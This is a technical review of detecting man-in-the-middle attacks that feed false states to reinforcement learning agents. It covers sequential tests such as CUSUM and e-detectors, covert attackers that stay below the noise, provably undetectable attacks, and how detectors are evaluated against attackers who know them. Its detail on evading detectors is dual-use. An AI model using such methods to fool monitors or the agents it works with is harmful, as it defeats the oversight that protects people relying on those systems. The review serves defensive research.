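*Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers an attacker who first learns how a system behaves by eavesdropping, then controls the real system while feeding the agent false states. The agent must detect the attack using its Q-function, the return it has learned to expect from each action in each state. The paper seeks guarantees that hold as the attacked episode grows without limit. Such guarantees would not ensure an alarm before the damage is done.

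## How can evidence be combined over time when the attack is unknown?

A detector can add up its scores over many steps, so that a long run of slightly unusual observations raises an alarm even if no single one would. The standard method, CUSUM, requires the distribution of the scores under attack. Other methods require less information, but all of them are slow to detect an attacker who keeps the change at each step small enough.

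### Repeated tests

A detector with a false positive rate of 1% per step raises ten false alarms on average in 1,000 unattacked steps. If the steps are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or 99.996%. A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but delays detection of real attacks. If the score follows N(0,1) in normal operation and an attack adds 1 to it at every step, a threshold of 3.72 gives one false alarm per 10,000 unattacked steps on average, but the detector takes about 300 attacked steps to detect the attack. If the attack adds only 0.5, it takes almost 1,600.

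Quickest change detection is the statistical problem of noticing such a change early. The scores follow a distribution p₀ until some unknown step and p₁ from then on. The designer fixes F, the mean number of steps before a false alarm in normal operation, and looks for the rule that detects the change with the shortest delay. Gary Lorden's 1971 measure of this delay is its average when the change starts at the worst possible step, after the worst possible history of scores.

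### The CUSUM rule

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, starts at W₀ = 0 and updates its total at each step:

Wₜ = max(0, Wₜ₋₁ + log[p₁(xₜ)/p₀(xₜ)]).

It raises an alarm when W reaches a threshold b. The added term is the log-likelihood ratio for one score. Its average is negative in normal operation, so W keeps returning to zero. Under attack, the term's average is the Kullback-Leibler divergence D_KL(p₁ ‖ p₀), which is positive.

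For an attack that adds 1 to a score x with distribution N(0,1), the term is x − 0.5. If five successive scores are 0.3, −0.4, 1.6, 0.9 and 1.8, W takes the values 0, 0, 1.1, 1.5 and 2.8.

If the scores are independent and both distributions are correct, no rule with the same F has a shorter delay by Lorden's measure. For large F, the delay is approximately

log F / D_KL(p₁ ‖ p₀).

A shift of δ in a unit-variance normal score has a divergence of δ²/2. With F = 10,000, the formula gives a delay of about 18 steps for a shift of 1 and about 74 for a shift of 0.5. The delay depends on the logarithm of F, so reducing false alarms adds little delay. An Atari agent acts 15 times a second, so F = 10,000 means a false alarm every 11 minutes. Reducing the rate to one a day raises the delay for a shift of 1 from 18 steps to only 28.

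The reset to zero also stops clean steps from diluting later evidence, as they do in AD³, the detector that compares action sequences. In the earlier two-action example, AD³ needed about 110 attacked steps to detect an attack that began after 400 clean steps, and more if it began later. A CUSUM built for that attack would need about 30 steps regardless of when the attack began, but only because its designer knew how the attack changes the agent's actions.

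The formula overstates the delay when the shift is small. Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2025), in *Quickest Change Detection in Continuous-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, use exact formulas for a score that accumulates continuously:

F = (2/δ²)(eᵇ − b − 1) and delay = (2/δ²)(e⁻ᵇ + b − 1).

With F = 10,000, these give delays of about 15 steps for a shift of 1 and 49 for a shift of 0.5.

### When the designer expects the wrong attack

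A CUSUM built for a shift of 1 adds x − 0.5 at each step. If the true shift is 0.5, the average term is zero, so W reaches the threshold only through random fluctuations. For smaller shifts the average is negative, so W keeps falling back to zero, as it does in normal operation. The table shows approximate delays for F = 10,000, calculated by treating W as a continuous random walk.

| True shift | CUSUM built for the true shift | CUSUM built for a shift of 1 |
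|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 15 |
| 0.5 | 49 | 73 |
| 0.25 | 153 | 524 |
| 0.1 | 605 | 2,825 |

Designing a CUSUM for too small a shift does much less harm. One designed for a shift of 0.5 detects a shift of 1 in about 18 steps, only three more than the best possible. Designing for the wrong direction is worst, because if the CUSUM is meant to detect increases, an attack that lowers the score makes an alarm even less likely than in normal operation.

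An attacker who acts only some of the time also lowers the average shift. If the attack shifts the scores by 1 on a random quarter of the steps, the average shift is 0.25, and the CUSUM designed for a shift of 1 takes roughly 300 steps to detect the attack. It takes 524 steps to detect a constant shift of 0.25, because the scores vary less.

### Preparing for a family of attacks

A designer who doesn't know p₁ may still be able to list a family of candidates p_θ. The generalised likelihood ratio uses whichever candidate θ and starting step k fit the data best:

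max over k and θ of Σᵢ log[p_θ(xᵢ)/p₀(xᵢ)], for i = k to t.

For an unknown shift in a normal score, the best-fitting θ is the average score since step k. Under suitable conditions, the delay approaches log F / D_KL(p_θ ‖ p₀) for every attack in the family as F grows. But the detector has to reconsider every possible starting step, so its memory and computing time keep growing, as Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022) point out in *E-detectors*. Limiting the detector to a recent window stops this growth, but the best window length depends on the size of the change, which is unknown.

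A detector can also run one CUSUM for each of K candidate attacks and raise an alarm when any of them reaches log(K·F). The mean time to a false alarm is still at least F. With 1,000 candidates, the threshold rises by log 1,000, or 6.9, which adds about 14 steps to the delay for a shift of 1. If one of the candidates is close to the real attack, not knowing the attack therefore hurts detection much less when the detector has time to collect evidence than when it must decide from a single step.

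A method that needs less computation uses only the candidate that is hardest to detect. Hou, Bidkhori and Banerjee (2024), in *Robust Quickest Change Detection with Sampling Control*, call a member p̄ of the family least favourable if the term log[p̄(x)/p₀(x)] is at least as likely to exceed any given value under every other member as under p̄ itself. For example, if the attack shifts a normally distributed score upwards by 0.5 or more, the least favourable case is a shift of exactly 0.5. A CUSUM built for p̄ then has a delay of at most about log F / D_KL(p̄ ‖ p₀) for every member of the family.

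Such a p̄ may not exist. If attacks can shift the score by 0.5 in either direction, a CUSUM built for one direction fails in the other, so the designer needs two. Hou and colleagues also assume that the designer knows p₀ exactly and that observations are independent. Their method can skip observations while there is little sign of a change, and they prove that skipping doesn't increase the detection delay in the limit of rare false alarms. For an agent, this could save computing time if each score requires several runs of a large network.

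### Deriving the family from the attacker's aim

A family is more convincing if it follows from what the attacker wants. *Quickest Detection of Adversarial Attacks Against Correlated Equilibria* (Kazari, Kanellopoulos and Dán, 2025) studies a game that several players repeat many times. In each round a mediator, such as a map server that recommends routes, draws one action for each player from a joint distribution π and tells each player only their own action. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium, meaning that no player gains by ignoring their recommendation while the others follow theirs.

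The attacker replaces π with another distribution in order to lower one player's payoffs. That player knows π but sees only their own payoff u in each round. Kazari and colleagues prove that, for a given Kullback-Leibler divergence from π, the most harmful distributions have the form

τ_θ(u) ∝ π(u)e^(−θu), with θ > 0.

In one of their examples, a version of the game of chicken, the victim normally earns 6.08 per round on average. With θ = 0.07, the chance of the best payoff, 9, falls from 33% to 27%, and the chance of a payoff of 3 rises from 33% to 41%. The average loss is about 0.5 per round.

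Their detector applies the generalised likelihood ratio to all values of θ that cause at least a chosen minimum loss. Without this minimum, the attacker might do best by causing a tiny loss indefinitely. With a minimum loss of 0.5 and F = 50,000, the detector took around 500 rounds to flag the attack with θ = 0.07. The victim lost less than 250 in total, about 8% of what it would normally earn in 500 rounds. The simple delay formula gives about 600 rounds, because the two distributions are so similar. The detector also worked in a traffic game with 528 players on a model of the Sioux Falls road network.

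The detector is asymptotically optimal against attacks in this family as the penalty for false alarms grows. Kazari and colleagues note that an attacker who knows the detector may do more damage with a distribution outside the family. In tests, the detector also caught attacks chosen at random from all those that caused the minimum loss, but these attacks were not designed to exploit it.

The game is also simpler than most reinforcement learning tasks because the players' actions don't affect what the mediator recommends next. Kazari and colleagues know of no analytical solution for the general case.

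### Observations that depend on history

An agent's raw observations are not independent. For example, a car driving slowly beside a wall measures similar short distances for many steps. If the detector gave each one a high score because short distances are rare in the records, W would grow at every step even without an attack.

The detector can avoid this by comparing each observation with what the history predicts:

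log[p₁(oₜ | hₜ)/p₀(oₜ | hₜ)],

where hₜ is again the agent's history. With a probabilistic dynamics model, the detector can use the standardised error as its score. If the model is correct and its errors are normally distributed, this score follows N(0,1) whatever happened before. The errors are then independent even though the observations are not, and the calculations for CUSUM apply to them.

Adding up errors also magnifies faults in the model. Suppose the model's predictions in some part of the environment are always wrong by 0.3 standard deviations in the same direction. A single-step test with F = 10,000 would raise a false alarm there about once in 3,200 steps. A CUSUM built for a shift of 0.5 with the same F would raise one after about 130 steps, because it can't distinguish the model's bias from a weak attack.

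Prediction errors may also contain less evidence of an attack than the observations do. The attacker who kept adding 2 metres to a car's distance caused a large error only at the first step, so a CUSUM would accumulate little after that.

Some systems are hard to predict because their true state keeps changing in unknown ways. *RoS-Guard* (Zhu, Huang and Yang, 2026) models the readings of such a system as Hθₜ plus noise, where θₜ is the unknown state and H describes how the sensors respond to it. The method ignores any part of the readings that some state could explain, and applies a generalised likelihood ratio to the rest. For example, if two sensors measure a car's distance from a wall, a real change in distance moves both readings equally, so only the difference between them is evidence of an attack, and the method can't detect an attacker who shifts both equally.

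*RoS-Guard* allows H to be uncertain, which matters in power grids because weather changes the properties of the lines. But the designer must supply a set that contains the true H, and lower and upper limits on the size of the detectable changes. The method also assumes normally distributed noise that is independent from step to step.

### Controlling false alarms without a model of the attack

An e-process is a running measure of evidence that controls false alarms under weaker assumptions. It is never negative, and its expected value in normal operation is at most 1 at any stopping time. A stopping time is any rule for when to stop that uses only the data so far, such as "stop at the first alarm". A running product of likelihood ratios is one example, but an e-process can also be built without specifying p₁ or the exact form of p₀.

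To detect a change at an unknown time, Shin and colleagues start a new e-process at every step and add them all together. The sum M is an e-detector, which means that in normal operation its expected value at any stopping time τ is at most the expected value of τ. If the detector raises an alarm when M first reaches F, then

F ≤ E[M_τ] ≤ E[τ],

so the mean time to a false alarm is at least F. This proof doesn't require independent observations or any assumption about the attack.

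A simple e-detector can use the alarms of an existing single-step detector. Suppose the single-step detector's false positive rate in normal operation is at most 1%, regardless of what happened before. At each step, the e-detector adds 1 to M, then multiplies the result by 10.9 if the single-step detector raised an alarm, or by 0.9 if it did not. The average multiplier in normal operation is at most 0.01 × 10.9 + 0.99 × 0.9 = 1. During a long period without alarms, M settles at 9. Three alarms in a row then raise it to 109, 1,199 and about 13,100, which is enough for a final alarm with F = 10,000.

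Combining evidence over time can make a weak detector useful. The unweighted sum of ten squared scores caught only about 8% of attacked steps at a 1% false positive rate. If the attack continues and each step has about an 8% chance of triggering an alarm, M reaches 10,000 after roughly 100 steps.

The multipliers still depend on a guess about the attack. With these values, M tends to grow only if the single-step detector catches more than about 4% of attacked steps. A designer can average several e-detectors with different multipliers, and the average is also an e-detector. According to the review *Sequential change-point detection* (2022), the number of e-detectors needed depends on the threshold and on the gap between the normal and changed distributions.

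The condition "whatever happened before" is also hard to meet, because calibration on recorded episodes usually controls only the average false positive rate. If the single-step detector's false positive rate is 10% in fog, M will reach 10,000 after about 60 steps of fog, and the guarantee no longer applies.

Other nonparametric methods avoid specifying the shape of p₀. For example, a detector can rank each new score among recorded normal scores and test whether high ranks have become too common. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) presents e-detectors as an extension of earlier tests for exchangeability, the condition that the order of the data carries no information. An agent's raw observations are not exchangeable, though prediction errors from a good model may be close to exchangeable.

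*Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) describes a method for data with a limited set of values, such as an Atari agent's actions. The method estimates p₀ from records and replaces p₁ with universal coding, a form of data compression that adapts to patterns it has not seen before. If universal coding compresses recent data much more than the normal model does, the data have probably changed. The method needs enough attacked data to learn the new pattern.

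None of these methods guarantees fast detection of every attack. Shin and colleagues derive bounds on detection delay only for certain kinds of distribution, and they assume that data after the change are independent of earlier data. An attacker who responds to the agent's latest actions breaks this assumption, so the bounds on delay no longer hold, although the limit on false alarms still does.

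### Attackers who hide until a deadline

Average detection delay is a poor measure if the harm happens at a particular moment, such as when a car reaches a junction. Vasantam, Towsley and Veeravalli (2022), in *Quickest Change Detection in the Presence of Transient Adversarial Attacks*, instead calculate the chance that a detector misses an attack for a fixed number of steps. Their attacker has limited resources for hiding. If the attacker uses more per step, each step looks more normal, but the resources run out sooner and the attack then becomes easier to detect.

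Vasantam and colleagues find the best rate for an attacker to use its resources and the number of sensors needed to counter it. In one example, 25 sensors kept the chance that the attack went undetected for 15 steps below 5%. However, the designer has to know the attacker's total resources. The example also allows a 10% false positive rate per step, so 15 steps without an attack would have a 79% chance of at least one false alarm.

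### Attackers who stay just below the noise

An attacker who knows F can choose the size of the change to suit it. Ramtin and colleagues analyse this case for a detector that knows the shift δ exactly, which is the most favourable case for the defender. They find three possibilities as F grows and δ shrinks:

- If Fδ² grows without limit, the delay is approximately (2/δ²)log(Fδ²).
- If Fδ² approaches a positive constant, the delay is a fixed share of F. At δ = 1/√F, this share is about 56%.
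- If Fδ² approaches zero, the delay approaches F itself.

Ramtin and colleagues call the attacker covert in the last two cases because the delay is of the same order as the mean time to a false alarm. The simple formula log F / D_KL fails here. With F = 10,000 and a shift of 0.01, it gives a delay of about 184,000 steps, but a false alarm would usually end the wait long before then. The exact formulas give about 5,640 steps.

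A smaller shift also does less harm per step. If the harm per step is proportional to the shift, the total harm before detection is proportional to the shift multiplied by the delay. The exact formulas give these values for F = 10,000.

| Shift per step | Average delay | Total harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 15 |
| 0.5 | 49 | 25 |
| 0.1 | 605 | 61 |
| 0.03 | 2,556 | 77 |
| 0.01 | 5,640 | 56 |

The most harmful shift is close to 0.03, about three times 1/√F. The greatest possible harm grows in proportion to √F. Making false alarms 100 times rarer therefore lets a patient attacker do about ten times as much harm, even though the detection delay for an attack of fixed size hardly changes.

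This depends on how harm grows with the shift. If harm were proportional to the square of the shift, total harm would be 15 for a shift of 1 but 6 for a shift of 0.1, so an attacker would not benefit from using a smaller shift to hide. For an agent, the relationship may be very uneven. A small shift may change no actions in most states but cause a crash in a few.

An agent acts in discrete steps, and in general no exact formulas exist for that case. In *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2026) prove that the approximate formulas become exact as the change shrinks, provided the running total's overshoot past its limits also shrinks to zero. They show that this holds for normal and exponential distributions. The delay rates then match those in continuous time, with δ²/2 replaced by the Kullback-Leibler divergence. An attacker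 can also hide a change in the noise level instead of the average. For a normal score with variance 1, the attack is covert if the added variance shrinks at least as fast as 1/√F.

Both analyses assume that successive scores are independent and that the attacker keeps the same distribution after the attack begins. A detector that has to estimate the shift will generally be slower. The episode may also end before the detector raises an alarm, since an attack that takes an average of 2,556 steps to detect will usually go undetected in a 1,000-step episode. Carrying the total over from one episode to the next would help if the same attacker returns, but any bias in the model would also accumulate across episodes.

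## Are there attacks that no detector can see?

Yes, an attack is undetectable if it leaves the distribution of everything the detector receives unchanged. No test can then do better than chance, even if its designer knows exactly how the attacker behaves. To achieve this, the attacker must control every relevant observation and have an accurate model of normal operation. Staying hidden usually limits the damage the attacker can do.

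### Why identical records defeat every test

Let P be the distribution of the detector's whole record in normal operation, and Q its distribution under attack. A detector raises an alarm when the record falls in some set A. Its false positive rate is P(A) and its rate of missed attacks is 1 − Q(A). If P = Q, the two rates add up to

P(A) + 1 − P(A) = 1.

This holds for every A, so a designer can only trade false alarms against missed attacks. A detector that never raises an alarm has a false alarm rate of 0 and a missed attack rate of 1. Randomising the detector doesn't help, because it only averages over several choices of A. For example, a detector that tosses a coin has a rate of one half for both errors.

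Anyone who knows the attacker's rule ν can compute the likelihood ratio from the earlier formula for an attacked episode. Here that ratio equals 1 for every record, so knowing ν doesn't help.

### Small differences and repeated episodes

If P and Q differ slightly, the Kullback-Leibler divergence limits what any detector can achieve. With a false positive rate α and a missed-attack rate β,

α ln[α/(1 − β)] + (1 − α) ln[(1 − α)/β] ≤ D_KL(P ‖ Q).

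The left side is the divergence between the detector's answers ("alarm" or "no alarm") with and without an attack. Reducing a long record to a yes-or-no answer can't add information, so the left side is never larger than the right. For a false positive rate of 1%, the inequality gives these limits.

| Divergence | Highest possible true positive rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 0.01 | 3.1% |
| 0.1 | 13% |
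| 1 | 65% |

The best available test may do worse. If the score is normally distributed, a divergence of 0.01 corresponds to a shift of 0.14 standard deviations, and the best test then detects only 1.4% of attacks.

Cumulative tests work because the divergences of independent episodes add up. If each episode has a divergence of 0.01, the total after 100 episodes is 1, and the upper limit on the detection rate rises from 3.1% for one episode to 65%. For the normally distributed score, the best test's detection rate rises from 1.4% to 18%. If the divergence is exactly zero, more episodes add no evidence.

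Franzmeyer and colleagues use this divergence to define attacks with bounded detectability. Such an attack lowers the agent's return as far as possible while keeping D_KL(P ‖ Q) at or below a chosen limit ε. Their attacker doesn't know how many episodes the defender can collect, so it must guess how small ε has to be.

### What hiding costs the attacker

Franzmeyer and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with a one-step task. The agent starts in the first of two states with probability 1/3 and in the second with probability 2/3. It observes the state and chooses one of two actions. Its average return is 1 without an attack and 0 if the attacker always reports the wrong state.

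If the attacker always lies, the agent observes the first state in 2/3 of episodes instead of 1/3. To keep the frequencies normal, the attacker has to make equally many false reports in each direction. The attacker can misreport the first state every time it occurs, which is in 1/3 of episodes, and the second state half the times it occurs, which is in another 1/3. The agent then observes the first state with probability 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, the same as without an attack.

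The average return under this attack is 1/6, so the attacker does 5/6 of the damage it could do if it didn't have to stay undetected. It always lies about the first state because a truthful report of that state would help the agent more than a truthful report of the second. Truthful reports of the second state occur in 1/3 of episodes and raise the average return by 1/6, so each adds 1/2 to the return in its episode. A truthful report of the first state must then add 2, because the average return without an attack is 1/3 × 2 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 1.

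The table compares this attack with two that change the frequencies. The last column is for a simple detector that raises an alarm if the agent observes the first state at least 11 times in 20 episodes.

| First state misreported | Second state misreported | Average return | Divergence per episode | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | Never | 1 | 0 | 4% |
| Always | 50% of the time | 0.167 | 0 | 4% |
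| Always | 60% of the time | 0.133 | 0.009 | 13% |
| Always | Always | 0 | 0.231 | 91% |

An attacker who expects only a few episodes might accept the small risk in the third row, but would do only slightly more damage.

The attacker in this example can go undetected because the starting state is random. If the agent always started in the same state and every action had a fixed result, the agent could work out its true state from its own actions, and any false observation would be inconsistent with normal operation. In longer tasks, an undetectable attacker also has to make each false observation follow from the previous one and the agent's action with the normal probabilities. Otherwise, even if every observation is possible, a defender can detect the attack by counting how often each one occurs.

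### Tests with a detector and with people

Franzmeyer and colleagues tested the idea on four simulated control tasks. They used Haider and colleagues' detector, which is based on probabilistic dynamics models, and added a cumulative test tuned to raise false alarms in 3% of episodes. The table gives the agent's average return, followed by the share of episodes that raised an alarm. The unconstrained attack uses the learned attacker that made simulated robots run backwards in an earlier study. The size of alterations was limited to 0.2 for both this attack and the bounded attack, and to 1 for the undetectable attack.

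| Task | No attack | Unconstrained | Bounded detectability | Undetectable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −189 (3.2%) | −1,387 (100%) | −980 (3.6%) | −1,205 (3.0%) |
| CartPole | 500 (3.2%) | 9 (100%) | 11 (3.7%) | 30 (3.1%) |
| HalfCheetah | 2,595 (3.1%) | −1,644 (100%) | −241 (0%) | 6 (2.9%) |
| Hopper | 958 (2.8%) | −762 (95.6%) | −261 (1.6%) | 679 (3.1%) |

Making the attack undetectable reduced the damage in every task, but by very different amounts. In CartPole it made almost no difference. In Hopper, the undetectable attack lowered the agent's usual return by only 29%.

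The results for the bounded attacks show only that this detector missed them. With a tighter limit of 0.05 on the alterations, it flagged none of these attacks in three of the four tasks, although it flagged about 3% of unattacked episodes. If that difference is not due to chance, the false observations were more predictable than genuine ones, and a detector that also checked for unusually low scores might have caught some of these attacks.

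Ten graduate students also watched short videos of Pendulum and CartPole and judged whether each showed the same system as an introductory video. They said the system was different in 34% of the unattacked videos, 81% of those under the unconstrained attack and 32% of those under the bounded attack. They noticed the unconstrained attack, but not reliably, since they also rejected a third of the normal videos. Franzmeyer and colleagues found no significant difference between the bounded attack and no attack, but with just over 100 judgements of each kind, they could easily have missed a real difference of ten percentage points.

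*Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also argues that realistic false images that fit the agent's history are hard to detect without access to the true state. It adds that an agent with some knowledge of the true state can notice them.

### Adding a source the attacker doesn't control

The proof that no detector works assumes that an attack leaves the distribution of the detector's whole record unchanged. If the record includes data the attacker can't alter, the false observations must match real ones both in their own distribution and in how they relate to that data.

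Suppose that the agent in the two-state task has a second, protected sensor that reports the true state correctly 90% of the time, with errors that don't depend on the state or the attacker. Without an attack, the two reports disagree in 10% of episodes. The undetectable attacker misreports the state in 2/3 of episodes, so the reports now disagree in

2/3 × 0.9 + 1/3 × 0.1 = 63%

of them. Each sensor still reports each state as often as before, and only the comparison reveals the attack. In general, if the second sensor is right with probability q and the attacker misreports a share m of episodes, the disagreement rate rises by m(2q − 1). Any sensor that does better than a coin toss therefore rules out a completely undetectable attack in this task. A poor sensor may still need many episodes to reveal one.

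The same is true of physical measurements. Suppose a car measures its distance from a wall with satellite positioning and with a protected radar, and each has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres. An attacker who adds 2 metres to the satellite distance shifts the difference between the readings by 2.8 standard deviations. Applied to each pair of readings separately, a one-sided test with a false positive rate of 1% catches 69% of these attacks. If the standard deviation of the radar's error were 5 metres, the same test would catch only about 3%.

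The second source doesn't have to be a separate device. In a grid world that Franzmeyer and colleagues describe, an agent finds its goal by looking at two coloured landmarks. An attacker who could alter only the landmarks' reported positions shifted both in the same direction and led the agent to the wrong cell. The distance between the landmarks stayed normal, but their distance from the walls changed. The agent could have detected the attack by checking that distance, and then navigated by the walls instead.

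An authenticated channel protects data from tampering between a sensor and the agent. The sensor attaches a code computed with a secret key to each reading, and the agent rejects any reading whose code doesn't match. The code must also cover a timestamp or counter, or an attacker could resend an old reading with its valid code. Authentication doesn't help if the attacker deceives the sensor itself, for instance by placing a printed pattern in front of a camera, because the sensor then attaches a valid code to the misleading image.

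A trusted reward that measures the harm also rules out attacks that are both harmful and completely undetectable, because an attack that lowers the average reward must change the distribution of rewards. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and an attack lowers their average by 0.2. The share of returns at or below a cut-off then rises by 20 percentage points when averaged over all cut-offs from 0 to 1, so it must rise by at least that much for some cut-off. A detector may still raise the alarm only after the damage is done. Franzmeyer and colleagues assume that the agent has no trusted reward. They conclude that software defences may not be enough and recommend protecting hardware and whole systems as well.

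### When neither side has a perfect model

If an attacker's model of normal operation is slightly wrong, evidence of the attack accumulates over time. If each false observation is off by 0.1 standard deviations in a constant direction, the divergence is 0.005 per step, or 5 over 1,000 steps. A detector with an exact model of the normal process and the direction of the error would catch about 80% of such episodes at a false positive rate of 1%. A real detector's model also has errors, so detection depends on whether the attacker's model or the detector's is more accurate.

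Rani (2023), in *Secure Reinforcement Learning And The Detection Of Man-In-The-Middle Attacks*, derives a condition of this kind for the man-in-the-middle attack described earlier. The false states follow P̂, the attacker's learned model of the true transition probabilities P. The agent has no such model, only its estimated Q-function, Q̂(s, a). After each step the agent computes

d = Q̂(s, a) − r − γV̂(s′),

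where V̂(s′) is the highest value of Q̂ in the next reported state s′. The detector averages d separately for every combination of state and action, and raises an alarm if the size of any average exceeds a threshold.

Suppose that Q̂ is never wrong by more than ε. Without an attack, every average settles within (1 + γ)ε of zero. Under attack, according to Rani, at least one average settles at a distance of ΦΔ − (1 + γ)ε or more. Here Φ is γ times the standard deviation of the true values across states, and Δ is a measure of the attacker's smallest model error, the second-smallest singular value of P − P̂. The two cases are therefore certain to separate if

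ΦΔ > 2(1 + γ)ε.

For example, if γ is 0.9, the values have a standard deviation of 5 and ε is 0.1, then Δ must exceed about 0.08. The published condition appears too lenient when the agent has several actions. Giving the agent four identical actions doubles Δ without increasing any average deviation, so for M actions the left side of the condition should be divided by √M. With four actions, Δ in the example would have to exceed about 0.17.

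Rani calls this condition an informational advantage. It fails if the attacker's model is perfect, because Δ is then zero. It also fails if all states have the same value, because false transitions then leave the expected return unchanged. A detector with its own transition model might still detect these false transitions. The guarantee requires the agent to keep revisiting every combination of state and action, and it sets no limit on how long detection takes.

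Rani's algorithm sets its threshold using an estimate of the attacker's model error, which a defender is unlikely to have. A threshold just above (1 + γ)ε would need only an upper bound on the agent's own error. The attacker's error would then determine whether detection is guaranteed, but the defender wouldn't need to know it to build the detector.

An attacker who knows the system completely and sees the agent's actions is undetectable, as Rani notes. If the attacker can't see the actions, the agent can add small random changes to them, called a watermark, and check whether the observations reflect those changes. Suppose a car switches at random between 1.9 and 2.1 metres a second every half second. Genuine readings show it covering 0.1 metres more in the faster intervals, but false readings computed without knowledge of the switches show no such difference. If the measured distance also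 varies independently between intervals with a standard deviation of 0.2 metres, about 250 intervals are enough to make the expected difference four times its standard error. An attacker who can read the speed commands can include the difference in the false readings.

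## How should a claim to detect unknown attacks be tested?

Designers who claim their detector catches unknown attacks should finish it before they see the test attacks, then test it on kinds of attack that played no part in its design. The test should also include attackers who know how the detector works, and plenty of normal operation with harmless changes such as new weather.

1. Record clean episodes and divide them into separate sets for building the detector, setting its threshold and testing it.
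2. Fix every setting, including the response to an alarm.
3. Run families of attack that the designers have not used, at several strengths, starting times and durations.
4. Let an attacker who knows the finished detector try to defeat it.
5. Run clean episodes with harmless changes, sensor faults and an updated policy.
6. Report false alarms, delays and returns for whole episodes.

### Fixing the detector first

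A detector is no longer independent of the test attacks if its designers use test results to choose its settings. AD³'s designers did this, choosing its settings by grid search on the same five attacks they reported. *Learning to Verify* (2026) describes a stricter arrangement for images, with four separate portions of training data and a test set reserved for the final evaluation. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) describes a detector that sets its threshold using only clean images, with a target false positive rate of 2%. But its designers use attack examples to select its features, so they also test it on attacks they did not use for selection.

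Designers should divide an agent's data into training and test sets by episode. Neighbouring steps are so similar that dividing by step would put near-copies of the training data into the test set. Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, describes a similar problem with detectors of attacks on computer networks, where a random division put records from one attack session into both sets. When Zaro instead trained on the earliest 70% of each kind of traffic and tested on the latest 30%, one neural network's detection rate on known attacks fell from 99.9% to 96.2% and its false positive rate rose from 1.0% to 1.6%.

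The threshold needs to be tested on clean episodes that were not used to set it. Suppose a designer sets it at the highest score in 100 clean episodes. The expected false positive rate on new episodes is then about 1%, but there is a 5% chance that the true rate exceeds 3%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, the designer needs about 300 further clean episodes without a false alarm, or about 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1%.

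### Holding out whole families

Zaro planned to use altered versions of known attacks as a stand-in for new ones, added unseen attack families only to check whether the stand-in was realistic, and found that it was not. The table shows detection rates at a 1% false positive rate for four detectors trained on families such as password guessing and port scanning. The middle column gives the worst result on altered versions of known attacks. For the last column, Zaro left one family at a time out of the training data and averaged the detection rates on the omitted families.

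| Detector | Altered known attacks | Unseen families |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 99.7% | 76.2% |
| XGBoost, another combination of decision trees | 99.7% | 40.2% |
| Convolutional network | 90.9% | 25.8% |
| Transformer | 94.6% | 22.8% |

Even leaving out a family of attacks proves little if the training data still includes a similar one. All four detectors caught every unseen attack that flooded a target from many machines, probably because they had trained on floods from a single machine. *FeatureLens* (2025) reports results for 16 combinations of training and test attacks, but they come from only four attacks, including FGSM and PGD, which are also similar to each other. Four attacks allow only 12 pairings of different attacks, so the other four combinations presumably use the paper's mixed test set, which may include the training attack.

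For agents, the attack families should differ in what the attacker does as well as in how the attacker computes the alteration. Wu and colleagues distinguish attacks at every step, attacks at chosen moments, targeted attacks and constant attacks. A test could add replayed genuine frames and learned attackers that plan ahead.

Normal-only detectors need this test as much as attack-trained ones. Zaro tried two simple ones, an autoencoder and an isolation forest. An isolation forest measures how easily random divisions of the data separate a case from the rest. At a false positive rate of 1%, the two detectors caught on average 4.6% and 10.5% of attacks, respectively, although their AUROCs were 0.90 and 0.88. Normal traffic includes many odd but harmless records, and at this rate an attack raises an alarm only if it looks stranger than 99% of normal records. More sophisticated normal-only detectors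 might do better.

Designers should also repeat the whole procedure, including training, because a single run can be unrepresentative. In one of Zaro's five runs, the transformer caught 88% of one unseen attack family, but it caught none of it in the other four.

### Varying strength, timing and duration

Larger changes can make an attack easier or harder to detect, depending on what the attacker knows about the detector. Granese and colleagues found that detectors recognised large alterations to images more easily than small ones, but their attackers did not know about the detectors. An attacker who does know can use a higher limit on changes to find more ways to avoid an alarm. One of Zaro's attackers could query the detector and use its scores. When Zaro raised this attacker's limit from 0.2 to 0.5, the convolutional network's detection rate fell from 90.9% to 18.7%.

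Many tests start the attack and the detector at the same time, which *Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* calls unrealistic. A test should also include attacks that are already under way when the detector starts and attacks that begin late in an episode. A detector that averages over the whole episode responds slowly to late attacks. The attacks should last anywhere from a single false observation to the rest of the episode. Guo and Huang tested PolicyGuard with pixel triggers of different sizes and opponent triggers with different numbers of moves.

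Testing each attack at five strengths, three starting times and three durations gives 45 conditions. About 140 episodes per condition are enough to estimate the detection rate reasonably precisely, but this requires 6,300 attacked episodes for each attack, which is practical only in simulation.

### Attackers who know about the detector

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, test detectors against three kinds of attacker:

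- A zero-knowledge attacker doesn't know that there is a detector.
- A limited-knowledge attacker knows what type of detector it is and how its designers trained it, but has neither the trained detector nor its exact training data.
- A perfect-knowledge attacker also knows the detector's parameters.

A detector that fails against the zero-knowledge attacker will also fail against the limited-knowledge and perfect-knowledge attackers, and one that withstands the perfect-knowledge attacker should withstand the other two. The limited-knowledge test is therefore informative only for detectors that withstand the zero-knowledge attacker but fail against the perfect-knowledge attacker.

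Carlini and Wagner examined ten detectors from seven papers, including those by Metzen, Grosse, Hendrycks, Li and their co-authors. Six were significantly less effective than researchers had believed, even against a zero-knowledge attacker. All ten failed against a perfect-knowledge attacker; five gave no extra protection, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple images. For example, Grosse and colleagues' extra output class caught 98.5% of Carlini-Wagner examples on handwritten digits after training on that attack, but an attacker who knew about the extra class succeeded every time with alterations only about 10% larger.

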